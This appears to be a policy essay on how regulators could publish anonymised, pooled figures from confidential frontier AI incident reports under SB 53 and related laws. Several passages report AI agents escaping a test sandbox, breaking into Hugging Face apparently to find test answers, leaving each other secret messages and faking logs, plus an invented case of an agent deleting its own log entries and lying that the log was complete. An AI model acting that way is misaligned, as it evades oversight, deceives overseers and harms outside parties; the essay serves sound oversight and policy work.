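# Publishing pooled statistics from confidential AI incident reports and risk assessments

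## What regulators hold in confidence and why pooled figures are proposed

AI companies have begun to send governments safety information that the governments may not release. California, New York and Illinois have each enacted a law requiring the builders of the most powerful AI models to report serious safety incidents, according to *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a comparison of the three laws by the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank. California acted first, with the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025 (SB 53). Companies file their reports with the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), and the reports are exempt from public-records requests. The state instead publishes a yearly summary that pools the reports and names no company.

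Statistical offices have long handled business data this way, publishing wage and sales totals for whole industries and keeping each firm's return private. This is harder with AI because very few firms report, and a total over a few firms can reveal the figures of one of them.

### Who has to report

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models, as defined by the relevant law. According to the National Law Review's summary of California's SB 53, the term covers anyone who has trained, or started to train, a foundation model (a large general-purpose model) with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. If the company and its affiliates also took in more than $500 million in the previous calendar year, it is a "large" frontier developer and has the heaviest duties.

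About five firms is a fair working estimate of how many the laws cover, though it could be off by a few in either direction. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* puts the number at "only a handful of actors". According to *SB 53 FAQs*, an explainer on the Effective Altruism Forum, only OpenAI and xAI had publicly known training runs above the threshold in 2025. The best recent evidence is indirect. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) names five companies that published or updated fuller safety frameworks as American and European compliance deadlines approached: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. These companies were preparing for the laws, but that is not a legal finding that the laws apply to them. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) provides an upper figure, listing twelve companies with published frontier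 safety policies. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, included companies regardless of the size of their training runs, so the list also has firms such as Naver, Cohere and G42.

SB 53 requires incident reports only for models trained with more than 10^26 operations and merely encourages them for the rest. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, disclosed that Anthropic, where he is chief science officer, trained most of its 2026 models with fewer operations than that, including some that advanced the state of the art. The law still covers Anthropic, because a single larger run is enough to make a company a frontier developer, but Anthropic may not have to report incidents involving many of its models.

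### Why the evidence sits with the developers

A developer runs a new model inside the company before anyone outside can use it. Its staff read the logs, choose the tests, and are usually the first to learn that an AI agent (a model that carries out tasks on a computer by itself) has done something it should not have. Outsiders see what the company decides to show them. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), the expert study that preceded SB 53, found "systemic opacity in key areas" and listed safety and security practices, testing before release, and effects after release among the subjects on which the public lacks information.

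The companies say much the same. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* starts from the premise that the world cannot see what happens inside AI labs, and offers three measures from inside the company: how much AI research AI itself performs, how well staff can oversee the actions of AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. Companies seldom volunteer such information. When OpenAI's chief scientist published his company's record of pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text, Kaplan remarked that labs rarely share this data and published Anthropic's in return.

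Even an invited inspector may be unable to share what it learns. In the autumn of 2026, METR had a high level of access to Anthropic when it examined how much AI was speeding up AI research there. Its report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), contains the main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR added that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organizations were unsure what to make of it.

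The question became somewhat more urgent in 2026. The Governor of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), signed in September, cites AI agents that defeated their developers' security protocols and hacked other companies, sometimes for months before anyone noticed. Two months later, the state referred to dozens of cases in which models had escaped test environments and exploited weaknesses in outside platforms.

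Regulators do not receive reports of every incident. *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers, and that the state considered the break-in to fall short of SB 53's reporting threshold. The September order asked for advice on widening the definition to cover such cases. The state announced the resulting recommendations, which include broader incident reporting, in *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026). Until the law changes, the regulator's confidential records can omit incidents that newspapers have already covered.

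### The two documents

Cal OES receives two kinds of document from developers. The first is an incident report, which covers a critical safety incident that state laws require frontier developers to report. The California Legislature requires the form to include the date, the reasons the event qualifies, "a short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the event involved the company's internal use of a model. A developer must file within 15 days of discovering the incident. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must alert a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Developers may amend a report when they learn more, and members of the public can also file reports.

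An invented report might read as follows. The date is 3 March. During a long programming task, a coding agent deleted entries from the log of its own commands and then told staff that the log was complete. The incident qualifies because a frontier model deceived its developer to get around monitoring, in a way that raised the risk of a catastrophe. The incident involved internal use.

The other document is the internal-use risk assessment, in which a developer judges the catastrophic risk of using its own models inside the company. The statute defines "catastrophic" as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in property damage. The requirement applies only to large frontier developers, who send the state a summary rather than the full assessment. Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, the regulator's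 page for the scheme, gives the timetable as every three months, or another reasonable schedule that the developer sets and communicates in writing.

The following summary is invented. Over the past quarter, the company's newest model designed and ran most of its training experiments. Assessors think it unlikely that the model could copy its own weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) to an outside server without staff noticing. Their confidence is moderate because automated monitoring covered only four-fifths of the model's sessions.

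Incident reports are easier to pool than risk summaries because they record events, which anyone can count. A risk summary contains a judgement, the reasons for it and how sure the assessors were, so it is much less clear what adding five of them together would mean.

### Why the documents are confidential

Trade secrets are the most familiar reason for confidentiality. An account of why a model misbehaved may reveal how the company trained it, what tools it works with and how much of the company's research it now does. Anthropic explained its redactions to METR as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers." This argument has some force even for people who don't care about Anthropic's profits, since many of them would not want its competitors to go faster. But companies can easily apply it too broadly. CalMatters (2025), in its coverage of SB 53,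 called trade-secret claims a common way for companies to avoid sharing information about their models. Outsiders can't tell from a redaction whether it hides a trade secret or something embarrassing.

Security is another reason for confidentiality. A report on how an agent got out of its test environment describes a vulnerability that the developer may not have fixed yet. A risk summary may show which parts of a company's systems nobody is monitoring. The California Legislature therefore told Cal OES to restrict the internal-use reports to staff with a specific need to know. Officials may share incident reports more widely, with legislators, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies, but must first "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets, public safety, the developer's cybersecurity and national security. Both kinds of document are exempt from the California Public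 Records Act.

The last reason for confidentiality is to keep developers willing to report. Willingness matters even when reporting is compulsory, because the developer discovers the incident and decides, at least at first, whether it meets the definition. A company that expects its report to make the news has a motive to read the definition narrowly and to include as little as possible in the short and plain statement. Reports about models below the computing threshold are voluntary, and publicity could stop them altogether. The strength of this effect in AI is hard to judge because SB 53 took effect only in 2026. If developers would report just as fully without confidentiality, this reason would not justify withholding information from the public.

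### Who wants the information, and why

The usual case for disclosure starts from what policy researchers call the evidence dilemma. According to *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on carrying out SB 53, AI changes so fast that governments that respond early may lock in ineffective policies, while those that wait may leave people exposed to serious harm. More evidence makes both mistakes less likely. In the report's account, SB 53 is meant to supply that evidence. The law entrusts companies, which hold much of the technical expertise, with managing risks and disclosing the evidence behind their practices, and it gives public bodies the power to check.

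Confidential filings ease the dilemma of whether to act early or wait, but only for the people who can read them. A legislator in Sacramento may get a copy, while a ministry in Nairobi or a university researcher facing the same dilemma will not.

Writers of international assessments perhaps have the broadest need of any readers. An international assessment is a scientific review, by experts from many countries, of what AI systems can do and what risks they pose. The best known is the *International AI Safety Report*, which grew out of a 2023 summit of governments at Bletchley Park in England. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs it. More than 30 people wrote the second edition (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), with advice from a panel nominated by over 30 countries and international organisations, including China, the European Union and the United Nations. The writers have full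 discretion over the content and recommend no policies. The United Nations has a separate scientific panel on AI with a wider remit.

Bengio and colleagues describe their work as "a synthesis of the existing research", which in practice means mainly public evidence: papers, test results, and what companies have chosen to publish. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI were among the reviewers, so people with inside knowledge read drafts, but their comments do not replace data that readers can look up. On scams, fraud and similar criminal uses of AI-generated content, Bengio and colleagues found many documented cases but little systematic data on how common or severe they are. They also warned that testing before release has become less reliable because models more often recognise that they are being tested. If tests are less informative, records of what models do in actual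 use matter more, and developers hold many of those records.

An author of the next edition might want to know how often a frontier model evaded its developer's monitoring in the past year. A regulator that receives reports from every frontier developer could at least give the number of cases that met its definition, which one company's blog post could not, and the author would not need the companies' names. CalMatters expected California's first yearly summary, due in January 2027, to give some information about whether models can attack infrastructure or act without human direction, but not to identify which models pose the threat.

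### Removing a name is not enough

The California statute uses the phrase "anonymized and aggregated information". An aggregate is a figure computed over several developers, such as a count, a share or a trend. Information is anonymised when the publisher has removed names and anything else that directly identifies a company. A contributor is a developer whose reports enter a published figure, and the publisher is trying to protect contributors. A cell is one published number in a table, such as the number of incidents between April and June that involved internal use.

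A figure can satisfy both adjectives and still disclose what one company reported. Take a regulator that receives incident reports from just two firms, X and Y. At the end of the year it publishes a single cell: nine critical safety incidents. The figure is an aggregate, and no name appears anywhere near it. But X knows that it filed four reports itself, and

9 − 4 = 5,

so X now knows exactly how many Y filed. Y can do the same sum from its side and learn that X filed four. Neither firm needed a leak, a hacker or any statistical skill.

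A member of the public who knows neither firm's count cannot split the total of nine between them. But each firm can subtract its own count to find its competitor's, and trade-secret protection exists to keep such information from competitors. If either firm discloses its count in a blog post or a securities filing, every reader can work out the other's too.

With a third firm, Z, in the pool, X could work out only that Y and Z filed five reports between them, unless it also knew something about Z. It might, because staff move between companies and incidents reach the press.

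Statistical disclosure control is a set of methods for publishing statistics without revealing what any one contributor reported, such as withholding cells, merging categories, or altering the numbers slightly. Official statisticians developed these methods largely for censuses and business surveys, where thousands of people or firms may respond and withholding the few cells that could expose one of them loses little information. A table of frontier AI incidents would have only about five contributors, so most of its cells may carry that risk.

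## What the laws require regulators to publish

When a table pools data from about five contributors, each breakdown a regulator adds raises the chance of exposing one of them. The laws require few breakdowns. California's statute requires one yearly report on incidents and prescribes no table, category or count. It requires a separate report on whistleblowers. Ziosi and colleagues credit the statute with inspiring similar laws in New York and Illinois. The European Union collects similar incident reports but does not require anyone to publish figures from them.

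| Law | Who files | Who receives the filings | What the publication pools | First publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, incidents | Frontier developers; members of the public may also file | Cal OES | Critical safety incidents that Cal OES has reviewed | January 1, 2027 |
| California, whistleblowers | Staff who handle serious risks at frontier developers | Attorney General | Staff reports that the Attorney General has reviewed | January 1, 2027 |
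| New York | Frontier developers | An office in the Department of Financial Services | Critical safety incidents | January 1, 2028 |
| Illinois | Frontier developers | State authorities | Critical safety incidents | January 1, 2029 |
| European Union | Providers of the most powerful general-purpose models | The AI Office, part of the European Commission | Nothing | No duty to publish |

### California's yearly incident report

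The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), now in section 22757.13 of the state's Business and Professions Code, requires Cal OES to send the Legislature and the Governor an annual report beginning January 1, 2027. The report must contain "anonymized and aggregated information" about the critical safety incidents Cal OES has reviewed since the preceding report. Cal OES must leave out anything that would compromise public safety, national security, or a frontier developer's trade secrets or cybersecurity, and anything that another law prohibits it from releasing.

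The annual report covers incidents that Cal OES has "reviewed", and their number can differ from both the number that happened that year and the number that developers reported. Cal OES must review every report from a frontier developer, but the statute sets no deadline, so an incident that a company reports in December 2026 might first appear in the report due in January 2028. Cal OES may also review reports from members of the public, so the total could include incidents that no developer reported. Developers can volunteer reports about smaller models too, and the statute leaves unclear whether those belong in the total. Ziosi and colleagues list the triage of incident information among the early choices that will shape California's approach for years, and this choice will also determine what Cal OES's annual figures count.

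Fewer developers could end up reporting incidents to California. Cal OES can designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose reporting standards are at least as strict as California's. A developer that declares it will follow the federal standard, and does so, meets California's incident-reporting rules even if the standard doesn't require it to send California anything. If two of five developers did this, a statewide "total" might cover only the other three. This option is probably unavailable for now, since *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026), an article for the Center for European Policy Analysis, found that no federal law clearly requires companies to report AI agents that break out of their test environments.

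The pool could also change if the definitions change. By January 1, 2027, and every year after, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". A new computing threshold could add or remove several companies at once, so a rise in the yearly count might only mean that the list of companies grew.

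### No duty to pool the risk assessments

The annual report covers incidents only. Large frontier developers submit summaries of the risks from using their models internally through the same confidential portal (linked from Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page), but the statute does not require Cal OES to publish anything based on them. The summaries are also harder to share within government, because the provision that lets officials send incident and whistleblower reports to legislators and other agencies does not mention them.

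It is less clear whether Cal OES could choose to publish a pooled figure from the summaries, such as the share of developers whose assessors had only moderate confidence in their conclusions. The statute requires the agency to restrict access to the reports themselves but does not forbid publishing a statistic computed from several of them. However, the Legislature ordered a public-facing summary of one kind of document and not of the other, and a cautious lawyer might conclude that the omission was deliberate.

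When a large frontier developer releases a new model, it must publish a summary of its catastrophic-risk assessment under its own name, with redactions where necessary. But the law does not guarantee the public even anonymous pooled statistics on the risks of models the developer uses internally, which may be more capable than any it has released.

### Whether the public will see the report

SB 53 requires Cal OES to "produce" an annual incident report and "transmit" it to the Legislature and the Governor, but does not use the word "publish". The report will very likely still be public, because the public-records exemption covers the underlying documents, including whistleblower reports, but not the annual report itself. Anyone should therefore be able to request a copy.

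Ordinary practice also supports this. Cal OES's *Reports to the Legislature* page lists the agency's past reports by year, including an earthquake-warning business plan and a report on modernizing the 911 system. The State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, an entry in the state's online register of reports that agencies owe, has a space for a link to each year's document. As of early December 2026, the entry shows no filed report and gives January 1, 2027 as the first due date.

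### The separate report on whistleblowers

The California Attorney General must also produce an annual report, with the same starting date and recipients, containing anonymized and aggregated information about the reports from "covered employees" that the office has reviewed. Covered employees are staff at a frontier developer whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. SB 53 protects them when they report that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has broken SB 53. The Attorney General's report must exclude the same kinds of information as the incident report, as well as anything that would compromise the confidentiality of a covered employee.

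Readers could use the whistleblower figures as a partial check on the incident figures. Failing to report a critical safety incident violates SB 53, so an employee can tell the Attorney General about an incident that the company never reported to Cal OES. If Cal OES counted no incidents in a year but the Attorney General counted six employee reports of undisclosed incidents, readers would have reason to doubt the zero. Those six reports would still be allegations, and the count could be incomplete because employees may instead go to a federal authority or a manager, whose reports the Attorney General's total doesn't include.

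The Attorney General's figures on employee reports are harder to protect than the incident figures, because they put a person at risk as well as a company. If the Attorney General publishes that one report concerned an unreported incident, the company involved may well recognise its own case, and only a few of its employees may have known about it. The law forbids retaliation, but an employee who expects the company to guess who reported it may still stay silent. I therefore expect the Attorney General to publish less detail than Cal OES, perhaps only a single total.

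### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 both take effect at the start of 2027. According to Fischer and Presta, both laws use essentially the same definition of a critical safety incident as California but give developers 72 hours to report instead of 15 days. A company that reports within three days will often know less about what happened, so New York and Illinois may receive more reports that later need correcting. Both states should therefore say whether their published counts include incidents that were later found not to qualify.

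New York's first annual report is due on January 1, 2028, a year after its law takes effect. Illinois's is due on January 1, 2029, two years after its law takes effect. Anyone writing an international assessment in 2027 will have California's figures at most, and nobody will be able to compare all three states before 2029.

Even then, the comparison will give little independent evidence. The three laws cover mostly the same companies, and one serious incident could produce a report in each state. Adding the totals would then count it three times. A gap between the totals might reflect a different reporting period, a slower review or a stricter reading of the definition rather than a difference in how the models behaved.

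The agencies have different backgrounds, which may affect what they publish. Cal OES is an emergency-response agency, and its first concern with an incident report will be whether anyone is in danger. New York gave the job to an office inside its Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and insurers and routinely handles confidential company filings. That experience may make its staff more comfortable with publishing industry totals, though those totals would cover no more than a handful of frontier developers.

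The overlap also creates a confidentiality problem. If California withholds the number of incidents involving internal use and New York publishes it for the same companies and period, California's decision protects nobody. Unless the three state agencies agreed on what to withhold, the least cautious one would in effect decide for the others.

### The European Union

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", roughly the most powerful ones, to track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay. It also applies Article 78's confidentiality rules to everything the Office obtains this way, including trade secrets.

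Article 78 requires the Commission, national authorities and anyone else involved in applying the Act to respect the confidentiality of the information they obtain. In particular, they must protect trade secrets and source code, the effectiveness of inspections and investigations, public and national security, and the conduct of criminal or administrative proceedings. The article restricts disclosure but does not ban statistics, and it would probably allow a total that revealed nothing about any one provider. Because there are so few providers, the AI Office would need to show that its total met this condition.

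The Act does not require the AI Office to publish such a total. The omission looks deliberate, or at least the drafters had thought about public reporting, because they required it elsewhere. National authorities must post annual reports, or abstracts of them, online about regulatory sandboxes (schemes for testing AI systems under supervision), and the Commission must publish periodic evaluations of the Act. No comparable provision covers serious incidents with general-purpose models. The AI Office could publish pooled figures on its own initiative, but nobody could require it to.

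A researcher could still request the documents from the Commission under the EU's general access law, a 2001 regulation. The Commission may refuse if disclosure would harm commercial interests or an investigation, unless an overriding public interest favours disclosure. California's exemption for incident reports has no such public-interest test. In practice the difference may be small, because a request for a company's account of an unresolved security failure would fall under both EU grounds for refusal.

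The best-known European case shows how little anonymity a pooled figure might add. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the company notified the AI Office. Fischer and Presta report that the Office judged the disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation, although it remains unclear whether the Act obliged OpenAI to report the break-in. If the Office now published a count of one notification for the period, every informed reader would know it was OpenAI's. From a count of two, they would learn that there had been another notification, and OpenAI would know whether it had filed that one too.

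*Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 brief from the AI policy research organisation GovAI, notes that the EU does not require independent investigations or require developers to share lessons routinely across the industry. Published statistics would only partly make up for this, because a count can show that a kind of failure recurs but not how to prevent it.

The AI Act has a separate reporting system for "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants. Their providers report serious incidents to national authorities instead of the AI Office. An amendment known as the Digital Omnibus postponed the high-risk duties, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026). These duties now begin on December 2, 2027 for systems used in listed areas such as employment, and on August 2, 2028 for AI built into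 regulated products such as medical devices. Many more companies make high-risk systems than frontier models, so those reports may eventually be easier to pool safely, but they will contain little information about frontier developers.

### What "anonymized and aggregated" leaves open

SB 53 defines twelve terms, including "property" and "model weight", but not "anonymized" or "aggregated". Cal OES will have to decide what those two words mean.

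The statute's most important gap is that it does not specify who must be unable to identify the developer. Cal OES can publish almost any table without names if the developer only has to be unidentifiable to a newspaper reader, but very little if it must also be unidentifiable to a competitor that knows its own count. The statute's protection of trade secrets favours the stricter test.

The California Consumer Privacy Act offers a stricter model. It defines aggregate consumer information as information about a group that is "not linked or reasonably linkable to any consumer or household", and it excludes sets of individual records with the names removed. The Act protects consumers, and Cal OES has no obligation to use its definition for companies. If Cal OES did use it, a total for two firms would not qualify as aggregate information.

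"Aggregated" also doesn't specify what the agency must add together. A total could describe four incidents at one developer, or it could cover all developers for a single week and contain only one incident. The statute sets no minimum number of developers, incidents or months behind a published figure. Statistical agencies usually settle such points with a numerical rule, and Cal OES could adopt one without new legislation.

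The phrase also doesn't require the information to be numerical. Cal OES could describe recurring causes in words, for example that several incidents involved agents with more access than their task needed. An engineer at another company might find this more useful than a count. But an account of one incident would be hard to call aggregated, even if the agency removed the company's name and disguised the details carefully. The provision therefore probably doesn't allow the agency to publish such accounts, which are the most instructive kind of report. Publication with a developer's consent is a different legal route.

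If no developer reported an incident, Cal OES could publish a total of zero, which would reveal the exact count for every company. It is hard to see what harm this would do, but a rule that withheld every figure with too few contributors would withhold the zero too. This could matter as soon as the first report, since Fischer and Presta found that no breakout had clearly met the state definition by late November 2026. Deceptive behaviour inside a company may still have met it without becoming public.

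### How much a cautious agency may withhold

Suppose Cal OES reviews 14 incidents from five developers in its first year. It could publish a table counting incidents by type and quarter, with a separate column for internal use, or a single sentence giving only the total. Either would satisfy the text of the statute. An even more cautious agency might leave out the number and write that it had reviewed several incidents, most of them from internal use.

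The exclusions give officials a reason to publish the shorter versions. Publishing a figure that compromises a trade secret breaks an express prohibition, but no specific rule stops an official from publishing one sentence where a table would have been safe. No provision lets officials weigh the public's interest in a figure against the harm it might do.

Some of the grounds for withholding apply less well to incident counts than to detailed descriptions. California's trade-secret law protects information that has economic value because others don't know it, provided that the owner makes reasonable efforts to keep it secret. A description of how a company trained a model may easily qualify. The fact that the company had three incidents is much less likely to, since the main reason to hide it would be to avoid embarrassment. Similarly, the cybersecurity ground fits a description of an unfixed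 vulnerability much better than a yearly count. Both grounds become stronger as the published categories become narrower. For example, "one incident in which a model altered its own training code during automated research" reveals something about how a company works, even if the company isn't named.

The wording of the exclusion also supports publishing more, because it covers information that "would" compromise one of the protected interests. The California Legislature used a looser standard when it explained why the underlying documents should be confidential, citing information that "could" threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. That explanation, which the state constitution requires for any new limit on public access, does not mention trade secrets. The Legislature also directed that SB 53 be read liberally to serve its purposes, and listed giving the public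 timely and accurate information among its aims. These provisions give Cal OES a respectable legal argument for publishing a substantive table, but they do not require it to publish one.

Readers may not be able to tell which approach Cal OES took. A developer that redacts a document it publishes under SB 53 must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as security allows, and must keep the original for five years. Cal OES has no such duty for its own report, so a one-page summary could mean that little happened or that the agency left a great deal out. Cal OES could remove much of this doubt by voluntarily following the developers' rule and stating how many figures it withheld and on which statutory grounds.

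### The November 2026 recommendations

California may soon require more incident reports. In response to the Governor's September order, which asked about "a range of loss-of-control incidents", the state's Government Operations Agency worked with four outside experts and consulted Cal OES. The Governor released the agency's recommendations on November 18. They include expanded safety incident reporting, state-set safety standards, independent testing, emergency shutdown powers and a power to cap AI systems' development of their own successors.

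The announcement lists no change to the annual report itself, but expanded reporting would still affect it by adding more kinds of event to the pool. The expansion could be large if it followed GovAI's brief, which recommends mandatory reports on near misses and on incidents that models cause during training, evaluation and internal use. That pool might contain several reports from every frontier developer, whereas the present one might contain a few reports from one or two. Larger totals with more contributors are somewhat safer to publish and more informative. However, counts from before and after the change would not be directly comparable, since any jump would partly reflect the new definition.

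None of this is law yet. Moses (2026) notes in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* that California bills ordinarily take effect the January after they pass, and that taking effect sooner usually requires a two-thirds vote or another special route. A bill passed in 2027 would therefore normally apply from January 2028. The reports due in January 2027 and January 2028 would use the current definition, and the first report to cover a full year under a broader definition would be due in January 2029.

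## Turning incident reports into counts

Before Cal OES can publish a number, its staff must read each incident report and decide how to categorize it, which statisticians call coding. Different coding rules can produce different totals from the same reports. SB 53 defines a critical safety incident but leaves most of the coding rules to the agency.

### The definition

SB 53 lists four kinds of critical safety incident. The conditions below follow the statute's text on Counsel Stack, a legal research site, but the short names are not in the statute.

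1. Weight security: someone accesses, alters or steals a frontier model's weights without authorisation, and death or bodily injury results.
2. Catastrophic harm: a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
3. Loss of control: a developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
4. Deceiving the developer: a frontier model uses deceptive techniques to subvert its developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates a materially higher catastrophic risk. Deception does not count if it happens in an evaluation designed to elicit it.

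Catastrophic harm has the most conditions. Besides the thresholds of 50 people or $1 billion, the model must have been doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; evading the control of its developer or user; or acting without meaningful human oversight in a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it. A coder would also have to decide whether to count an attack that could have caused $1 billion of damage but caused $10 million. The most natural reading is that it doesn't count, though the wording is somewhat ambiguous.

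Only deception of the developer can qualify without any death, injury or property damage. Legislators chose this limit, and a September 2025 California Assembly committee analysis lists the narrowing of certain categories to incidents that "actually result in harm" as one of the changes to the bill. Most incidents in California's early reports will therefore probably be cases of deception, unless models start injuring people.

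Deception is also the hardest kind of incident to code consistently. An agent might delete log entries to hide what it did, or because someone told it to free up disk space. Even when the deception is clear, the coder must judge whether it demonstrates a "materially increased" catastrophic risk, and two careful people could disagree. Cal OES could have two staff members code every report separately and publish how often they agreed.

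California's whistleblower law also uses the term "critical safety incident", but defines it more broadly. Its definition, as FindLaw reproduces it, covers any foundation model, however little computing power the developer used. It also covers theft of weights that leads only to property damage. If a thief stole the weights of a smaller model and caused $2 million in losses without injuring anyone, an employee could report a critical safety incident to the Attorney General, but the developer would have no duty to report one to Cal OES. The two agencies' counts could differ even if everyone obeyed the law.

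### Why the OpenAI case did not count

The attack on Hugging Face is the clearest example so far of a serious event that California's definition did not cover. According to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack and had switched off the filters that normally stop them. The models found an unknown flaw in the one service connecting their test environment to the outside. They moved between machines until they reached one with internet access, then broke into Hugging Face, apparently to find the answers to the test. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reported that a Cal OES deputy director told legislators on August 10 that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting.

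Most parts of the definition are easy to rule out. Nobody appears to have died or been injured, so the attack did not qualify as a weight-security or loss-of-control incident. The catastrophic list does include cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight, and this was one, but the damage seems to have been far below the $1 billion threshold.

The deception category is less clear. The statute covers deception that causes no injury, and it excludes only evaluations designed to elicit the deception itself, whereas OpenAI's test was designed to elicit hacking. KQED reads the law more narrowly, as covering only incidents that kill, injure or do catastrophic harm, and as excluding the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. According to Mission Local, a later investigation by METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, found that the agents had left each other secret messages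 and faked parts of their own activity logs. Faking logs looks like a deceptive technique against the developer's monitoring, but a regulator could reasonably decide either way on the remaining question of whether it demonstrated a materially higher catastrophic risk.

The deputy director testified before late August, when METR and Redwood published their findings, but the agency's statement to Mission Local suggests its position has not changed. A spokesperson said the law is not meant to cover all security incidents at AI companies.

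California sued OpenAI in November. Smalley (2026), in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*, reports the state's allegation that company officials told the Attorney General's office OpenAI had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. If none of these cases caused an injury or met the test for deception, Cal OES would count none of them. The figure of 80 also depends on what OpenAI regarded as losing control. The state also alleges that the company refused to give detailed information about all the incidents it knew of.

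A zero from California would therefore mean only that no reviewed event met the state's definition, not that models stayed under control all year. The number could also jump even if models behaved the same as before. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that OpenAI wants the law to require companies to monitor for serious incidents, such as break-ins to computer systems, while they train and evaluate new models. If California also made those incidents reportable, one company could add dozens to the total in a year.

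### Which models count

The threshold of 10^26 operations decides which models' incidents a developer must report. It counts the original training run together with any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for good results) or other material changes. Suppose a developer uses 8 × 10^25 operations for the original run and 3 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning:

8 × 10^25 + 3 × 10^25 = 1.1 × 10^26.

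The finished model is over the threshold, although neither stage would have reached it alone.

Anthropic disclosed that it trained most of its 2026 models with fewer than 10^26 operations. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, reports a clarification on Twitter that this figure includes reinforcement learning. If it did not, some of those models could still have been frontier models under the law. Because it does, reporting an incident with one of them is voluntary. A reply to the post notes that, under Anthropic's statement, its most powerful models could still be above the threshold. If they are, Anthropic must report incidents with those models but not with the larger number below the threshold.

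A model that misbehaves during training may not yet count as a frontier model. The statute defines a frontier model as one that "was trained" with more than 10^26 operations, which arguably excludes a model that has used only 6 × 10^25 of a planned 2 × 10^26. Its developer is already a frontier developer, because starting the run is enough to qualify. Cal OES could sensibly use the planned total, but it should tell developers so before they decide what to report.

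The four required fields don't include the name of the model or how much computing power the developer used. Unless the developer volunteers this information, staff can't separate compulsory reports from voluntary ones. A yes-or-no question on the form would solve the problem.

### What the form can support

Three of the four fields on California's form can be tabulated fairly directly. The date gives incidents per quarter, the reasons the incident qualifies give incidents by type, and the internal-use question separates incidents involving internal use from the rest. Any other count depends on what the developer includes in the fourth field, a short plain statement describing the incident.

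The EU's template for the most powerful general-purpose models collects much more information. *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, an article from the law firm network act legal, lists nine items, including the harm, the chain of events and a root-cause analysis. Reports on the two forms would provide the data for the following tables.

| Possible table | California's form | EU template |
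|---|---|---|
| When incidents happened | Yes, from one date | Yes, from start and end dates |
| Type of incident | Yes, from the reasons it qualifies | Yes, mainly by type of harm |
| Internal use | Yes | No separate question |
| Severity | Only if the statement covers it | Yes, from the harm and who suffered it |
| Cause | Only if the statement covers it | Yes, from the root-cause analysis |
| Model involved | Only if the statement covers it | Yes |
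| How the developer found out | Only if the statement covers it | Only if the chain of events covers it |
| Near misses | No | Some, if monitoring links them to the incident |
| Exposure | No | No |

The invented report of 3 March, in which a coding agent deleted log entries and told staff the log was complete, shows how few details California's fields capture. Someone classifying the report could put it in the first quarter, under deceiving the developer, and mark internal use as yes. But the report doesn't include how staff found the missing entries, so a table of detection methods would have to list it as unknown. The developer might also not have known the cause when it filed the report.

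Exposure is the amount of use during which an incident could have happened, such as hours of work by AI agents. Neither form has a field for these hours. Suppose one developer has seven incidents in 70 million agent-hours and another has one in 2 million. The first has a rate of 0.1 per million hours and the second 0.5, so the developer with fewer incidents has the higher rate.

Cal OES could probably collect more information without a new law, because SB 53 lists what the reporting mechanism must include and does not forbid further questions. Optional tick-boxes for severity, cause and method of detection would be easier to code than free text. The agency should also explain what it means by "internal use", which the statute doesn't define. For example, if an outside tester has an incident with an unreleased model, the developer has not "deployed" the model in the legal sense, but calling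 the tester's work internal is odd.

### Comparing coding schemes

California sorts incidents partly by what the model or an attacker did, while the EU template's deadlines depend on the harm. According to act legal, providers have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment. These groups could also be the rows of a table. The Hugging Face attack would fit under cybersecurity breaches, which include cyberattacks, but California has no category for it. Theft of model weights belongs in the same EU group even if it injures nobody.

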